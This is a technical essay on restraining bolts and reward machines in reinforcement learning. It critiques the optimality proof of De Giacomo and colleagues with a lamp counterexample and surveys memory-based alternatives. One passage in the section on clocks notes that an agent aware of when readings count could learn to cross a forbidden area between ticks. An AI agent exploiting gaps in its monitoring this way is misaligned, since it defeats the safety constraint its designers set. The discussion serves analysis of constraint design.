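An agent needs the bolt's rewards only while it is learning, but a policy that reads $(q, s)$ needs $q$ for as long as it is in use. If someone removes the bolt from the trained corridor agent, $q$ stays at "waiting for A", so the agent goes left from C both times and fails on every run, which is worse than choosing at random.

This is easy to overlook when training happens in a simulator. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent learns in simulation and then acts in the real world. In the simulator, the bolt has virtual sensors, so it may only need to look up a variable to find a guest's age. At a real party, it needs real sensors that work throughout the evening. De Giacomo and colleagues expect a sufficiently trained policy to satisfy the constraint in the real world too, but this depends on those sensors working and on the simulator having modelled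 everything relevant.

A single missed reading can also cause lasting errors. If the bolt doesn't detect the agent's visit to A, the automaton stays in "waiting for A", and the agent turns back to A when it should go on to B.

Agents with reward machines also need labels after training, but they can compute the labels themselves. Parac and colleagues define a policy as a function of the current state and the entire trace of labels so far, and they require the trace to contain enough information to determine rewards and termination.

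### Replacing the signal with memory

If an agent's record of features and actions determines the fluents, a good enough memory can replace $q$. In the corridor, the agent only has to remember whether it has been to A. For more complicated constraints, it would have to learn what to remember, and two experiments from 2026 support opposite conclusions about how well this works.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, compared automaton memory with two common substitutes, a recurrent network and a policy that received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the relevant signal as extra input. They used five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm. In the easier version of each task, a position had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The agents with automaton memory quickly learned to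 satisfy this every time, while the substitutes were competitive in only one of the five tasks. In the harder version, the position also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target region. The automaton agents still succeeded every time or nearly every time, while the substitutes did much worse than in the easier version.

The substitutes had enough information but had trouble learning to use it. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so a policy with the last 500 values had the complete history of the signal. However, the agents also differed in their rewards, which may explain some of the gap. The automaton agents received rewards derived from the automaton, while the others received a score for how robustly the run so far satisfied the formula.

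Brozovich, Zhang and Ying got better results from learned memory in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026). They trained one network, the predictor, to estimate from the agent's whole history how likely the agent was to satisfy the constraint later in the run. A second network, the actor, chose actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features, without receiving the automaton state $q$. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep returning to two landmarks, visit a third after each visit to a fourth, stay away from a fifth and avoid colliding with another robot. The agent with the predictor earned an average reward of 0.0905. Two earlier methods that received $q$ earned 0.0724 and 0.0566, although they converged faster.

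The predictor had in effect learned the automaton. Brozovich and colleagues trained a linear classifier that read the automaton state from the predictor's hidden state with 99.6% accuracy. But the methods they compared also used different learning algorithms and rewards, so their result doesn't show that agents are better off without $q$.

The amount of training probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Bozkurt and colleagues trained each agent for 400,000 steps. The four-legged robot trained for about 346 million steps (1,000 rounds of 512 episodes, with 675 steps per episode). The predictor also had a direct training signal, because each run was labeled with whether the agent later satisfied the constraint.

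Brozovich and colleagues also tried a constraint that no finite automaton can express, which was to do one errand any number of times and then a second errand exactly as many times. Even an automaton limited to 15 repetitions needs 137 states, and an agent using it averaged 2 repetitions, compared with 7.37 for the agent with the predictor. Agents with the same type of memory network but no predictor managed about 1. The higher result may not be due to the predictor alone, because the agent with the predictor also gave extra weight to runs with high rewards. When Brozovich and colleagues used the weakest weighting they tested, that agent also managed only 1.

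Their method needs someone to judge the agent's runs during training, but not afterwards. This would solve the problem of keeping the bolt attached, as long as the agent's history determines the automaton state. In their experiments it does, because every proposition is a function of the agent's own state and action. A new guest's age isn't, so no memory of this kind would reveal it. (A later section deals with estimating $q$ when the history leaves it uncertain.)

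Their proof that the predictor's features can replace $q$ is also limited because it assumes that, in any given state of the environment, different automaton states have clearly different probabilities of success. Suppose the corridor agent must visit both ends in either order, and it moves at random during training. When it returns to C with one move left, its chance of success is 1/2 whether it has been to A or to B. The two cases have different automaton states and require different moves, but a predictor can be perfectly accurate without distinguishing them.

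Rewards can also carry part of the information in $q$. If the bolt gives part of the reward when the agent reaches A, an agent that remembers receiving it knows that it should now go to B. If the bolt gives a reward only at the end, the reward comes too late to guide the third move. The agent also can't use rewards to distinguish "waiting" from "broken" if neither state earns anything. And the bolt has to keep monitoring the fluents to give rewards at the right time, so it still needs its sensors even if it sends rewards instead of $q$.

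### When the bolt takes its readings

The 2019 set-up assumes that the agent and the bolt sample the world at the same moments, once after every action.

Even the order of events within a step can matter. In the construction by Brafman and colleagues, the automaton reads the state that the agent is leaving, so $q$ is always one step behind. This is harmless if the agent can see the current state. If the fluents are hidden, the agent would have to act before $q$ reflected the latest ones, and a robot that must serve each guest immediately would choose the drink without the bolt's help. De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) avoid this by having the automaton read the new fluents $\ell'$ before the agent acts. How much delay an agent can tolerate depends on the task. In the corridor, a one-step delay is acceptable because the agent learns about its visit to A by the time it is back in C. With a two-step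 delay, the agent would go left again and fail.

In 2024, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption that every reading counts. They add a clock, a function that looks at the fluents so far and decides whether the current reading is one that the constraint should consider. If the clock ticks whenever fluent $a$ is true, for example, the trace

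$$\{a,b\},\ \{b\},\ \{c\},\ \{a\},\ \{b,c\}$$

reduces to $\{a,b\}, \{a\}$, and the constraint applies only to this shorter trace.

If a finite automaton with states $q_c$ and transition function $\delta_c$ describes the clock, it can be combined with the constraint automaton:

$$(q_c, q) \to \begin{cases} (\delta_c(q_c, \ell'),\ \delta(q, \ell')) & \text{if the clock ticks} \\ (\delta_c(q_c, \ell'),\ q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

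In the combined machine, the clock's part advances at every step and the constraint's part advances only on a tick. Building this machine takes polynomial time. A separate clock also makes constraints easier to write. With a clock, "$p$ holds at the second reading" is written "next $p$". Without one, if $c$ is the fluent that triggers the readings, the formula becomes "not $c$ until ($c$ and next (not $c$ until ($p$ and $c$)))".

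The choice of clock can determine whether a constraint is satisfiable. The corridor agent can be at A or B only after an odd number of moves. If only the readings after an even number of moves count, the agent can never satisfy the constraint, even though it can walk from A to B.

De Giacomo and colleagues first define the clocked problem with policies that may read the fluents as well as the agent's features. They then argue, by the same method as in 2019, that a policy needs only $s$ and the combined state $(q_c, q)$, not the fluents. The agent therefore receives the clock's state too. This can be a problem for a safety constraint, because an agent that knows when the next reading counts can learn to cross a forbidden area between readings. Such a run satisfies the constraint as written, so the designer has to make sure that nothing important can happen between ticks.

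The clock only discards readings. Each new $s$ still comes with a new $\ell$, so the model doesn't cover a bolt whose messages arrive late or one that needs several readings during one agent action.

Constraints with real-time deadlines need more memory than a small set of automaton states. In the set-up of Bozkurt and colleagues, steps can have different durations, and an agent that must return to the middle in time needs to know how long ago it reached the target. The agent's memory is therefore a list of automaton states, each with a clock value, and every new deadline can add another entry. In their experiments, they limit the list to 50 entries. If a new deadline doesn't fit, the agent permanently loses the reward attached to it, as if it had missed the deadline.

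## When the agent's features and the automaton state are enough

De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) claim in Theorem 6, their main result, that an agent can learn an optimal policy from $q$ and $s$ alone, without the fluents or any memory of earlier steps. This is not true in general. One step of the proof holds only if the current fluents add nothing to predictions already based on $q$, $s$ and the action. The theorem is correct if this condition is added as an assumption.

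### The theorem and its proof

De Giacomo and colleagues define a solution as a policy that maximises the expected total reward, where the policy may use the whole history of automaton states and agent features. Theorem 6 reduces this problem to ordinary reinforcement learning on a decision process whose states are the pairs $(q, s)$. An optimal policy for the pairs is supposed to be optimal for the original problem too. (With several constraints, $q$ stands for the states of all the automata together.)

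The proof starts from a process with states $(s, \ell)$. Its transition probabilities are fixed, but the bolt's rewards depend on the history. Adding the automaton state gives a process with states $(q, s, \ell)$, in which the rewards depend only on the latest step:

$$P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = \begin{cases} P(s', \ell' \mid s, \ell, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, \ell') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

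This is a genuine MDP, but the agent can't see all of its state. The rest of the proof is meant to show that $\ell$ can be dropped. For a policy $\rho$ that chooses $a = \rho(q, s)$, it goes like this:

1. The reward for a step depends on $q'$, $s$, $a$ and $s'$, but not on $\ell$ or $\ell'$. Call it $R$.
2. The value of the policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows: $v(q, s, \ell) = \sum_{q', s', \ell'} P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a)\,[R + \gamma\, v(q', s', \ell')]$.
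3. Since $q' = \delta(q, \ell')$, one can compute $q'$ from $q$ and $\ell'$ without knowing $\ell$.
4. Hence $P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, a)$.
5. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation therefore no longer contains $\ell$, so the value does not depend on $\ell$ and can be written $v(q, s)$.
6. Summing over $\ell'$ gives $v(q, s) = \sum_{q', s'} P(q', s' \mid q, s, a)\,[R + \gamma\, v(q', s')]$, which is the Bellman equation of an MDP with states $(q, s)$.

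Everything here is sound except the word "hence" in line 4.

### The independence condition

The probability in line 4 is a product of two factors:

$$P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(s', \ell' \mid s, \ell, a) \times P(q' \mid q, \ell')$$

Line 3 is about the second factor, which is 1 for the correct $q'$ and 0 for every other. That factor does not contain $\ell$, but the first one does. For example, an automaton that counts rainy hours updates its count using only the current count and the next reading, but the chance of rain in the next hour still depends on whether it is raining now.

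What line 4 needs is the independence condition. For every combination of $q$, $s$ and $\ell$ that can occur, and for every action,

$$P(s', \ell' \mid s, \ell, a) = P(s', \ell' \mid q, s, a)$$

In words, given the automaton state, the agent's features and the action, the current fluents give no further information about the next features and fluents. If this holds, the proof is valid, and an agent that could also read the fluents would do no better than one that reads only $q$ and $s$. This second result is stronger than the theorem. The theorem therefore covers the cases in which $q$ already contains everything useful about the hidden fluents.

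A slightly weaker condition is enough. The agent's rewards depend on the fluents only through the automaton, so it suffices that $P(q', s' \mid q, s, \ell, a)$ is the same for every $\ell$. To check this, consider the best value the agent can achieve with a given number of steps left. With no steps left, the value is zero whatever $\ell$ is. If the value with $k$ steps left does not depend on $\ell$, then the value with $k + 1$ steps left is

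$$\max_a \sum_{q', s'} P(q', s' \mid q, s, \ell, a)\,[R + \gamma\, v_k(q', s')]$$

and nothing in this expression varies with $\ell$ either.

Once someone has broken a rule, the strict condition can fail while the weaker one holds. In the beer-and-coke rule whose automaton stores the guest's age, a wrong delivery sends the automaton to "broken", and $q$ no longer includes the age. The guest's current age still predicts their age at the next step, so the strict condition fails. But the automaton stays in "broken" whatever the age, so the weaker condition holds.

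The weaker condition is a form of bisimulation. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes bisimulation as the strictest way of merging states, since it merges only states with exactly the same expected rewards and transitions. Here, the merged states are the triples $(q, s, \ell)$ with the same $q$ and $s$.

### The lamp

A small example shows that the theorem fails without the condition. A lamp starts lit and switches between lit and dark at every step. At each step the agent either waits or presses a button, which does not affect the lamp. The constraint is that the agent presses the button at some point and that the lamp is lit at the step after its first press. None of the agent's sensors respond to the lamp or the button, so $s$ never changes.

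The formula is "not pressed until (pressed and lit)", where the fluent "pressed" means the agent has just pressed the button and the fluent "lit" means the lamp is lit. The automaton has three states. It stays in "waiting" until the first press, then moves to "satisfied" if the lamp is lit and to "broken" if not.

If the agent presses on its first action, the world moves to step 1, where the lamp is dark, and the constraint is broken. If the agent waits once and then presses, the world moves to step 2, where the lamp is lit. The first press succeeds if it falls on an even-numbered action and fails otherwise.

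The agent sees the same pair, "waiting" and the constant $s$, before every decision up to its first press. A deterministic policy on $(q, s)$ must therefore either press immediately, which breaks the constraint, or wait forever, which never satisfies it. Its probability of success is 0 in both cases. A randomised policy that presses with probability $p$ at each step succeeds if its first press falls on an even-numbered action:

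$$p(1-p) + p(1-p)^3 + p(1-p)^5 + \dots = \frac{p(1-p)}{1 - (1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

This is 1/3 for $p = 1/2$ and about 0.47 for $p = 0.1$. It approaches 1/2 as $p$ shrinks toward 0, but at $p = 0$ it drops to 0 because the agent never presses. The policy "wait, then press" succeeds with probability 1. De Giacomo and colleagues' definition of a solution allows this policy because a solution may depend on how many steps have passed. So the best solution is not a policy on $(q, s)$, contrary to the theorem.

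The example satisfies all the assumptions stated in 2019. The next $s$ and $\ell$ have a fixed distribution given the current ones and the action, the agent's own features form a (trivial) MDP, and the bolt and the agent take their readings at the same moments. But the example violates the independence condition. Pressing in "waiting" leads to "satisfied" with probability 0 if the lamp is lit and 1 if it is dark, although $q$ and $\ell'$ still determine $q'$.

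The same gap appears in the lemma before the theorem in the 2019 paper, where De Giacomo and colleagues replace policies that use the history of $(q, s)$ with policies that use only the current pair, "without loss of generality". The current triple is enough for an agent that also reads $\ell$, but an agent that can't read $\ell$ may learn something about it from the history, as the lamp agent does by counting.

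Researchers had long known that this can happen when an agent confuses two states. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an environment with two states that look identical to the agent. There are two actions, and a different one is correct in each state. The correct action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. A deterministic policy without memory earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. Choosing actions by coin toss earns zero on average. Alternating between the actions loses $R$ at most once and then earns $R$ at every step. Since $R$ can be any size, confusing two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

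### Why the averaged process has no fixed probabilities

The last step of the proof defines the transition probabilities of the $(q, s)$ process by summing out the fluents. For the lamp, this requires a single probability that pressing in "waiting" leads to "satisfied". The true probability is 0 on odd-numbered actions and 1 on even-numbered ones. An average over many episodes depends on how often the agent is still waiting at each of those times, and so on its behaviour. A third of its presses succeed if it presses with probability 1/2, but only one in eleven if it presses with probability 0.9.

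Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give the general formula for what a learning agent estimates in such a case. In the notation used here, it is

$$P_\mu(q', s' \mid q, s, a) = \sum_{\ell} P(q', s' \mid q, s, \ell, a)\; \zeta_\mu(\ell \mid q, s)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy the agent follows while learning and $\zeta_\mu(\ell \mid q, s)$ is how often, in the long run, the fluents are $\ell$ when the agent sees $q$ and $s$. Under the independence condition, the first factor is the same for every $\ell$. The weights then add up to one and $\mu$ drops out, which leaves a fixed decision process. Otherwise, a change of policy changes the process that the agent is trying to learn.

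The process isn't Markov either, because a longer history can improve predictions. In an example by Allen and colleagues, an agent treats two of four states as one. When it acts at random, one action returns it from the merged state to its starting point half the time. But if it has just arrived from the starting point by the other action, the first action returns it every time. To predict correctly, the agent may have to remember where it was arbitrarily many steps ago. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about merged states in general. Many decision processes are compatible with one way of merging, each corresponding to a different choice of weights.

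This effect appears in Q-learning, one of the most common learning algorithms, which estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the lamp agent presses with probability 1/2 while learning, receives a reward of 1 for success, and discounts by 0.9 per step. Its estimate for pressing converges to 1/3, the average success rate of its presses. Its estimate for waiting converges to $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$, because the algorithm treats the situation after waiting as the same one. The agent therefore learns to press immediately, with an estimated success rate of 1/3, but a press on the first action always fails. Other exploration rates change the estimates, but the agent still learns to press immediately.

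Sinha and colleagues propose keeping several tables of estimates and cycling through them. With one table for odd-numbered actions and one for even-numbered ones, the lamp agent would learn to wait and then press. They tested this on a long row of cells where the correct action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. With perfect information, the agent can reach a discounted total of 10. The best deterministic policy based on its observation alone reaches 4.02. Cycling through three policies raises this to 7.48 and nine policies to 9.61, but four policies reach only 6.18. The cycle's length has to suit the hidden pattern, so a designer who doesn't know the pattern has to guess the length.

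### Which kinds of dependence meet the condition

The independence condition splits into two requirements, because

$$P(s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(s' \mid q, s, \ell, a) \times P(\ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a, s')$$

The hidden fluents must not affect the agent's next features. Given those next features, the current fluents must also not help to predict the next fluents.

A labelling function $\ell' = L(s, a, s')$ meets the second requirement because $s$, $a$ and $s'$ determine the next fluents. The requirement is also met if the next fluents are a function of $q$, $s$, $a$ and $s'$. In both cases the first requirement must still hold separately. Research on reward machines usually ensures that it does by assuming that $s$ is the complete state of an MDP.

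The condition can fail even when the fluents are a function of the agent's whole record. For example, the number of steps so far determines whether the lamp is lit. The agent's record contains that number, but $q$ and $s$ do not.

When the fluents are partly random, the condition depends on whether the randomness persists. If a robot's gripper slips on one attempt in ten, independently each time, one slip doesn't change the chance of another, so the condition holds even though the robot can't predict any particular slip. A guest's age is different because it stays the same throughout the evening, so the robot would benefit from knowing it now. The condition doesn't depend on how predictable the fluents are for the agent, since a coin tossed afresh at every step meets it and a lamp that switches at regular intervals does not.

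Fluents that the agent influences without seeing them often persist too. Consider again the robot with a punch machine and a button that always selects alcohol-free punch. Pressing once and then serving always works, but nothing in $q$ or $s$ changes when the robot presses. A deterministic policy on $(q, s)$ either presses forever or serves without pressing, in which case it serves alcohol half the time. A randomised policy that presses with probability $p$ at each step succeeds with probability

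$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

as long as $p$ is below 1. The robot can get as close to certainty as it likes by pressing many times before it serves, but it can't reach it. If it could sense which action it had just taken, one press would be enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. "It must not rain during the party" violates it, since rain now makes rain at the next step more likely. This does no harm, because the robot can't affect whether it rains. "No alcohol to minors" also violates the condition if the robot can't detect age, but the robot can still satisfy the constraint by serving everyone coke. A violation matters only if the best action depends on the hidden fluents and the agent can't find a substitute that works whatever their values.

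A designer with a simulator can test for violations, because the simulator provides both sets of features. The designer records $q$, $s$, $\ell$ and $a$ at many steps, along with the $q'$ and $s'$ that follow, and checks whether knowing $\ell$ improves predictions of $q'$ and $s'$ from the other three. For the lamp, the improvement would be obvious after a few presses.

### What the experiments tested

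The experiments appear in *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) and in the 2019 paper, which adds the party robot. (LDLf is a more expressive relative of LTLf.) They all used $n$-step Sarsa, which estimates the value of an action from the rewards the agent collects over the next $n$ steps, plus the estimated value of the situation it then reaches. The settings were $n = 100$, a discount factor of 0.999 and random exploration in 20% of steps. The agent stored its situation as two integers, one for $s$ and one for $q$.

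The bolt's early rewards for progress through the automaton followed this formula:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$$

Here $\Phi(q)$ is higher when fewer transitions separate $q$ from an accepting state, so the agent gains reward when it moves closer to acceptance and loses reward when it moves away. An episode ended when the automaton accepted, when acceptance became impossible, or after a maximum number of actions.

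| Task | Agent features | Fluents | Training time | Measure of success | Independence condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks, agent moves and fires | paddle, ball position and direction | which bricks remain | 5 minutes | columns cleared in order | fails |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks, agent only moves | same | same | 1 hour | columns cleared in order | fails |
| Sapientino, two cells of each colour | position | cell colour, beep | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits | holds |
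| Sapientino, three cells of each colour | position and heading | cell colour, beep | 1 hour | 21 correct visits | holds |
| Cocktail Party | position, location of items and people | identity, age, items received | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries | holds |

The grid task with fixed colours is Sapientino, an educational game for children, in which 21 cells each have one of seven colours. The robot must not count the same cell twice, but it can't tell from its position which cells it has already visited. The formula refers to individual cells, so the automaton has to keep track of which ones have been visited.

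In Cocktail Party, each guest has a fixed seat, so a guest's location determines their identity and age, and the automaton state records who has received what. If the guests swapped seats between evenings, the condition would fail, because how a delivery to the left table changed $q$ would depend on who was sitting there. Even then, the robot could succeed every time by taking a coke to the left table, a coke to the right table, and then a snack to each in the same order. It would need $q$ only to know how many deliveries it had made.

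In the 2018 version, De Giacomo and colleagues also moved the Sapientino agents to a grid world based on Minecraft. The agents learned ten tasks there in 5 minutes if they could move in any direction and in 15 minutes if they had to turn first. Their features and the learning algorithm stayed the same, and only the actions, the fluents and the automata changed. This is good evidence that a separate bolt lets the same agent learn new tasks without a redesign.

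The experiments are much weaker evidence for Theorem 6. The time limits ensured that training found a policy that satisfied the constraint, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that this policy is not optimal in general. The scores also come from the best policy found so far, run without exploration. Such a test can show that the algorithm can find a good policy on $(q, s)$, but not that the best policy on $(q, s)$ is the best policy overall.

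In the lamp example, no time limit would have been long enough. With the settings above, an agent that prefers waiting still presses on one step in ten because of exploration. Its presses succeed 47% of the time, while waiting leads to success about 50% of the time, so it continues to prefer waiting. It would satisfy the constraint in almost half of its training episodes. Without exploration, it would wait forever and score 0. A designer who saw only the training rewards might conclude that the agent was halfway to learning the task.

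### A constraint learned from a different agent

In a later study, *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (2020), De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues built the bolt's automaton from recordings of another agent. They had an expert play an easy version of each game while the bolt's sensors recorded the fluents. They labelled each recording as good or bad and built an automaton that accepted all the good ones and none of the bad ones. They then attached a bolt with this automaton to a learner that played a harder version.

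The expert and the learner had different abilities. In Breakout, the expert sensed only its own position and fired at the bricks without a ball, while the learner had to use a ball and could sense its position and velocity. In Minecraft, the expert could jump straight to a resource or tool, while the learner had to drive there. The two shared a record of fluents, such as "iron, wood, factory". *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the WhiteMech research group's own description of the experiments, adds that the recordings left out every step when no fluent was true. An expert that jumps and a learner that drives can therefore produce the same record, even though the learner needs many more steps.

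The researchers built the automaton with Angluin's L* algorithm, which normally relies on a teacher to judge whether particular traces are acceptable and whether the proposed automaton is correct. The expert couldn't do this, so a program made these judgments from the recordings, treating every trace as acceptable unless a recording showed it to be bad. The resulting automaton could be more permissive than the original rule, so the researchers checked the learner's final policy against the original automaton. They report that the learner succeeded in all three games, but give no figures.

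De Giacomo and colleagues favour small automata because they generalise better from a few recordings. A small automaton can leave the learner with too little memory, as in the beer-and-coke example. The preference for small automata apparently did no harm in these games, since each rule was a short sequence of events that the learned automaton had to track anyway.

The two descriptions of the study differ on Sapientino. According to the paper, neither robot can see its position on the grid, but WhiteMech lists the coordinates as part of both robots' states. The experiments must have included the coordinates, because a learner that sensed only its heading could not have completed the task. A deterministic policy that drove forward at some heading would receive the same $(q, s)$ in the next cell and drive forward again, so it could never drive to a coloured cell and then beep.

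### Why the Breakout agents succeeded

Breakout violates both requirements of the independence condition. The ball bounces off a brick that is still there and flies on if the brick is gone, so the agent's next features depend on a hidden fluent. The automaton state doesn't supply this information, because the rule is about complete columns and the automaton doesn't need to track individual bricks. Even without a bolt, the ball and the paddle alone don't form an MDP. The agents still learned to clear the columns from left to right.

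If the agent can fire and $q$ shows how many columns are finished, as it does in the 2020 version, the agent can stand under the next column and fire until $q$ changes. The number of hidden bricks left affects how long this takes but not what the agent should do.

The game's predictability probably helped the agent that has to use the ball. WhiteMech describes the 2020 versions of Breakout as deterministic. If every episode also starts the same way, a deterministic policy produces the same run each time. Such a policy can succeed if at least one successful run never requires two different actions at the same $(q, s)$. The lamp has no such run, because the agent must first wait and then press while seeing the same pair. In Breakout, $s$ includes the paddle's position and the ball's position and velocity, so the agent rarely sees the same pair twice, and even more rarely needs to respond differently.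 Random variation in the ball's launch would remove this advantage, since the same $(q, s)$ could then occur with many different arrangements of bricks.

The choice of algorithm probably helped too. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Q-learning often does poorly when agents can't observe everything relevant, whereas Loch and Singh found that Sarsa($\lambda$), which also uses rewards from many steps ahead, often does very well without any memory. Singh and colleagues explain that in tasks that end at a goal, averaging the total rewards of complete runs gives the correct value for each observation under the current policy, even if the observations aren't Markov. Methods that rely on the estimate for the next observation can get it wrong. With $n = 100$, the Breakout agents were closer to averaging complete runs. However, correct averages don't help if there is no good policy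 on $(q, s)$.

### From "guaranteed" to "as much as possible"

De Giacomo and colleagues have weakened their claim about satisfaction over the years, but not for this reason. In 2018, they wrote that an optimal policy for the problem "is guaranteed to satisfy" the goal formulas. That claim is too strong even if the independence condition holds, because a formula may be impossible to satisfy or the bolt's reward may be too small.

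The 2018 definition of the problem also differs from the later one in what a policy may read. It requires a policy based on the history of the agent's own features, but the theorem gives one that also reads $q$, which can contain information about the fluents that those features never reveal. The 2019 paper removes this mismatch by making $q$ part of the definition. De Giacomo and colleagues also warned in 2018 that ignoring the fluents may rule out better policies. The warning is correct but hard to reconcile with the proof, because if line 4 were always valid, an agent that already had $q$ could never gain anything by reading the fluents.

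By 2019, the claim had been weakened to conformity "as much as possible". In their 2020 summary, De Giacomo and colleagues kept that phrase and said that the result holds "under general circumstances". The independence condition is one way to specify those circumstances. Without it, even the weaker claim can be false. For example, the lamp agent could satisfy its constraint every time using only information it receives, but the best policies on $(q, s)$ succeed less than half the time.

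In 2022, the group republished the proof with the same step and left the theoretical conditions under which the separation works for future study. It also distinguished the problem from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent receives observations that don't fully reveal the state. It argued that in a POMDP the fluents are inaccessible and someone has to estimate them, whereas with a restraining bolt they remain visible and the agent doesn't use them. This difference matters for the bolt, which can update $q$ without error, but it makes no difference to the agent's policy whether a fluent is invisible or withheld. The state of the process is $(q, s, \ell)$ and the agent receives only $(q, s)$, so the agent faces a POMDP whose observations are Markov when the independence condition holds.

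## Recovering missing information with memory and imperfect detectors

An agent can sometimes use its past to recover missing information when $q$ and $s$ don't predict what comes next, or when it receives $q$ with errors or not at all. Memory can only recover information that once reached the agent, so the practical problem is to find out which parts of the past are worth keeping.

### Keeping track of probabilities

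The ideal memory is a belief, a probability distribution over whatever is hidden, given all past observations and actions. With a restraining bolt, the fluents are hidden. If an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and then receives $q'$ and $s'$, its new belief is

$$b'(\ell') \propto \sum_{\ell} P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a)\, b(\ell)$$

where $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to one.

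The robot that serves a minor from a punch machine can press a button to switch between alcoholic and alcohol-free punch. Without a sensor for the setting, it served alcohol half the time, however often it pressed the button. Suppose it now has a smell sensor that is right 80% of the time, the button works on nine presses in ten, and both settings are equally likely at the start.

1. The sensor reports alcohol. The weights are $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for alcoholic and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for alcohol-free, so the belief in "alcoholic" rises to 0.8.
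2. The robot presses the button. The setting is now alcoholic if it was alcoholic and the button failed, or if it was alcohol-free and the button worked. The belief is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$.
3. The sensor reports no alcohol. The weights are $0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.052$ and $0.74 \times 0.8 = 0.592$, so the belief in "alcoholic" falls to about 0.08.

If the robot serves now, it satisfies the constraint with probability 0.92, and more readings would bring that probability closer to 1. This assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the false readings come from beer spilled next to the machine, a second reading will probably be wrong for the same reason.

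The belief contains everything in the agent's past that bears on the future, so an optimal policy based on the belief is also optimal for the original problem (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Reward Machines*). But updating the belief requires the transition probabilities, which neither the agent nor the bolt has in the 2019 set-up. There can also be infinitely many beliefs, and planning with them is computationally hard, as the next section explains. Some problems need only a few beliefs. The lamp agent, for example, always knows whether the lamp is lit, so it needs to remember only one of two values.

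### Learning a machine to use as memory

If a few memory states are enough, an agent can try to learn them from experience. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues proposed this in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and developed it further in the 2021 paper. Their agent learns a reward machine, instead of receiving one from a designer, and uses the machine's states as its memory.

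In the main example, an agent moves between three rooms connected by a hallway and sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green room or the blue room, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating it. Many reward machines describe these rewards correctly. The simplest gives 1 for each cookie eaten but has no memory, so it doesn't help the agent find the next cookie. A three-state machine can guide the agent to press the button, then try the blue room, then try the green room if the blue one was empty. A four-state machine distinguishes "no cookie", "cookie in one of the two rooms", "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room".

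Toro Icarte and colleagues call the four-state machine perfect. Let $o_t$, $a_t$ and $u_t$ be the agent's observation, its action and the machine state at step $t$, and let $h_t$ be the agent's complete record of observations and actions up to and including that step. A perfect machine satisfies

$$P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(r_t, o_{t+1} \mid u_t, o_t, a_t)$$

for every history. In words, once the agent knows the machine state, the rest of its past doesn't improve its predictions. This is close to the independence condition, but it concerns the agent's own record instead of hidden fluents, so an agent can test it without access to the bolt's sensors. If it holds, an optimal policy on $(o, u)$ is optimal overall. It isn't necessary, because the three-state machine also supports an optimal policy.

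A perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs and the machine's inputs distinguish every combination of action and observation. The punch robot can reach infinitely many beliefs by taking more and more readings, so this result doesn't guarantee a perfect machine for it.

Testing the definition directly would require fitting a model of the next observation for every candidate machine, which is expensive if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a cheaper test. A labelling function turns each observation into a label such as "green room, cookie". For each machine state $u$ and label $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of labels that came next anywhere in the recorded data. The search looks for the machine that minimises

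$$\sum_t \log |N_{u_t, \sigma_t}|$$

Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway. At this point, a machine that doesn't remember the empty room has seen the green room both with and without a cookie. One that does remember has seen the green room only with a cookie, so its set is smaller and its score is better.

With unlimited data from a policy that tries every action, any perfect machine that fits the size limit achieves the best possible score. But a machine with the best possible score may still be imperfect, because the score depends only on which labels are possible, regardless of how likely they are. For example, if remembering something would change the probability of an event from 45% to 95%, the agent might act differently, but the score wouldn't improve because both outcomes remain possible.

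The search is difficult. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four methods on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. Constraint programming, an exact method, tended to do best with the smaller sets of data. A simple local search did best with more data. It starts from a random machine, changes one transition at a time, and restarts when no single change helps. On the cookie task, with a million steps of experience and at most ten machine states, the average scores (lower is better) were 26,462 for local search, 28,367 for constraint programming, and 30,710 for integer programming. Local search scored almost the same, 26,463, with a limit of five states, as one would expect if four states are enough.

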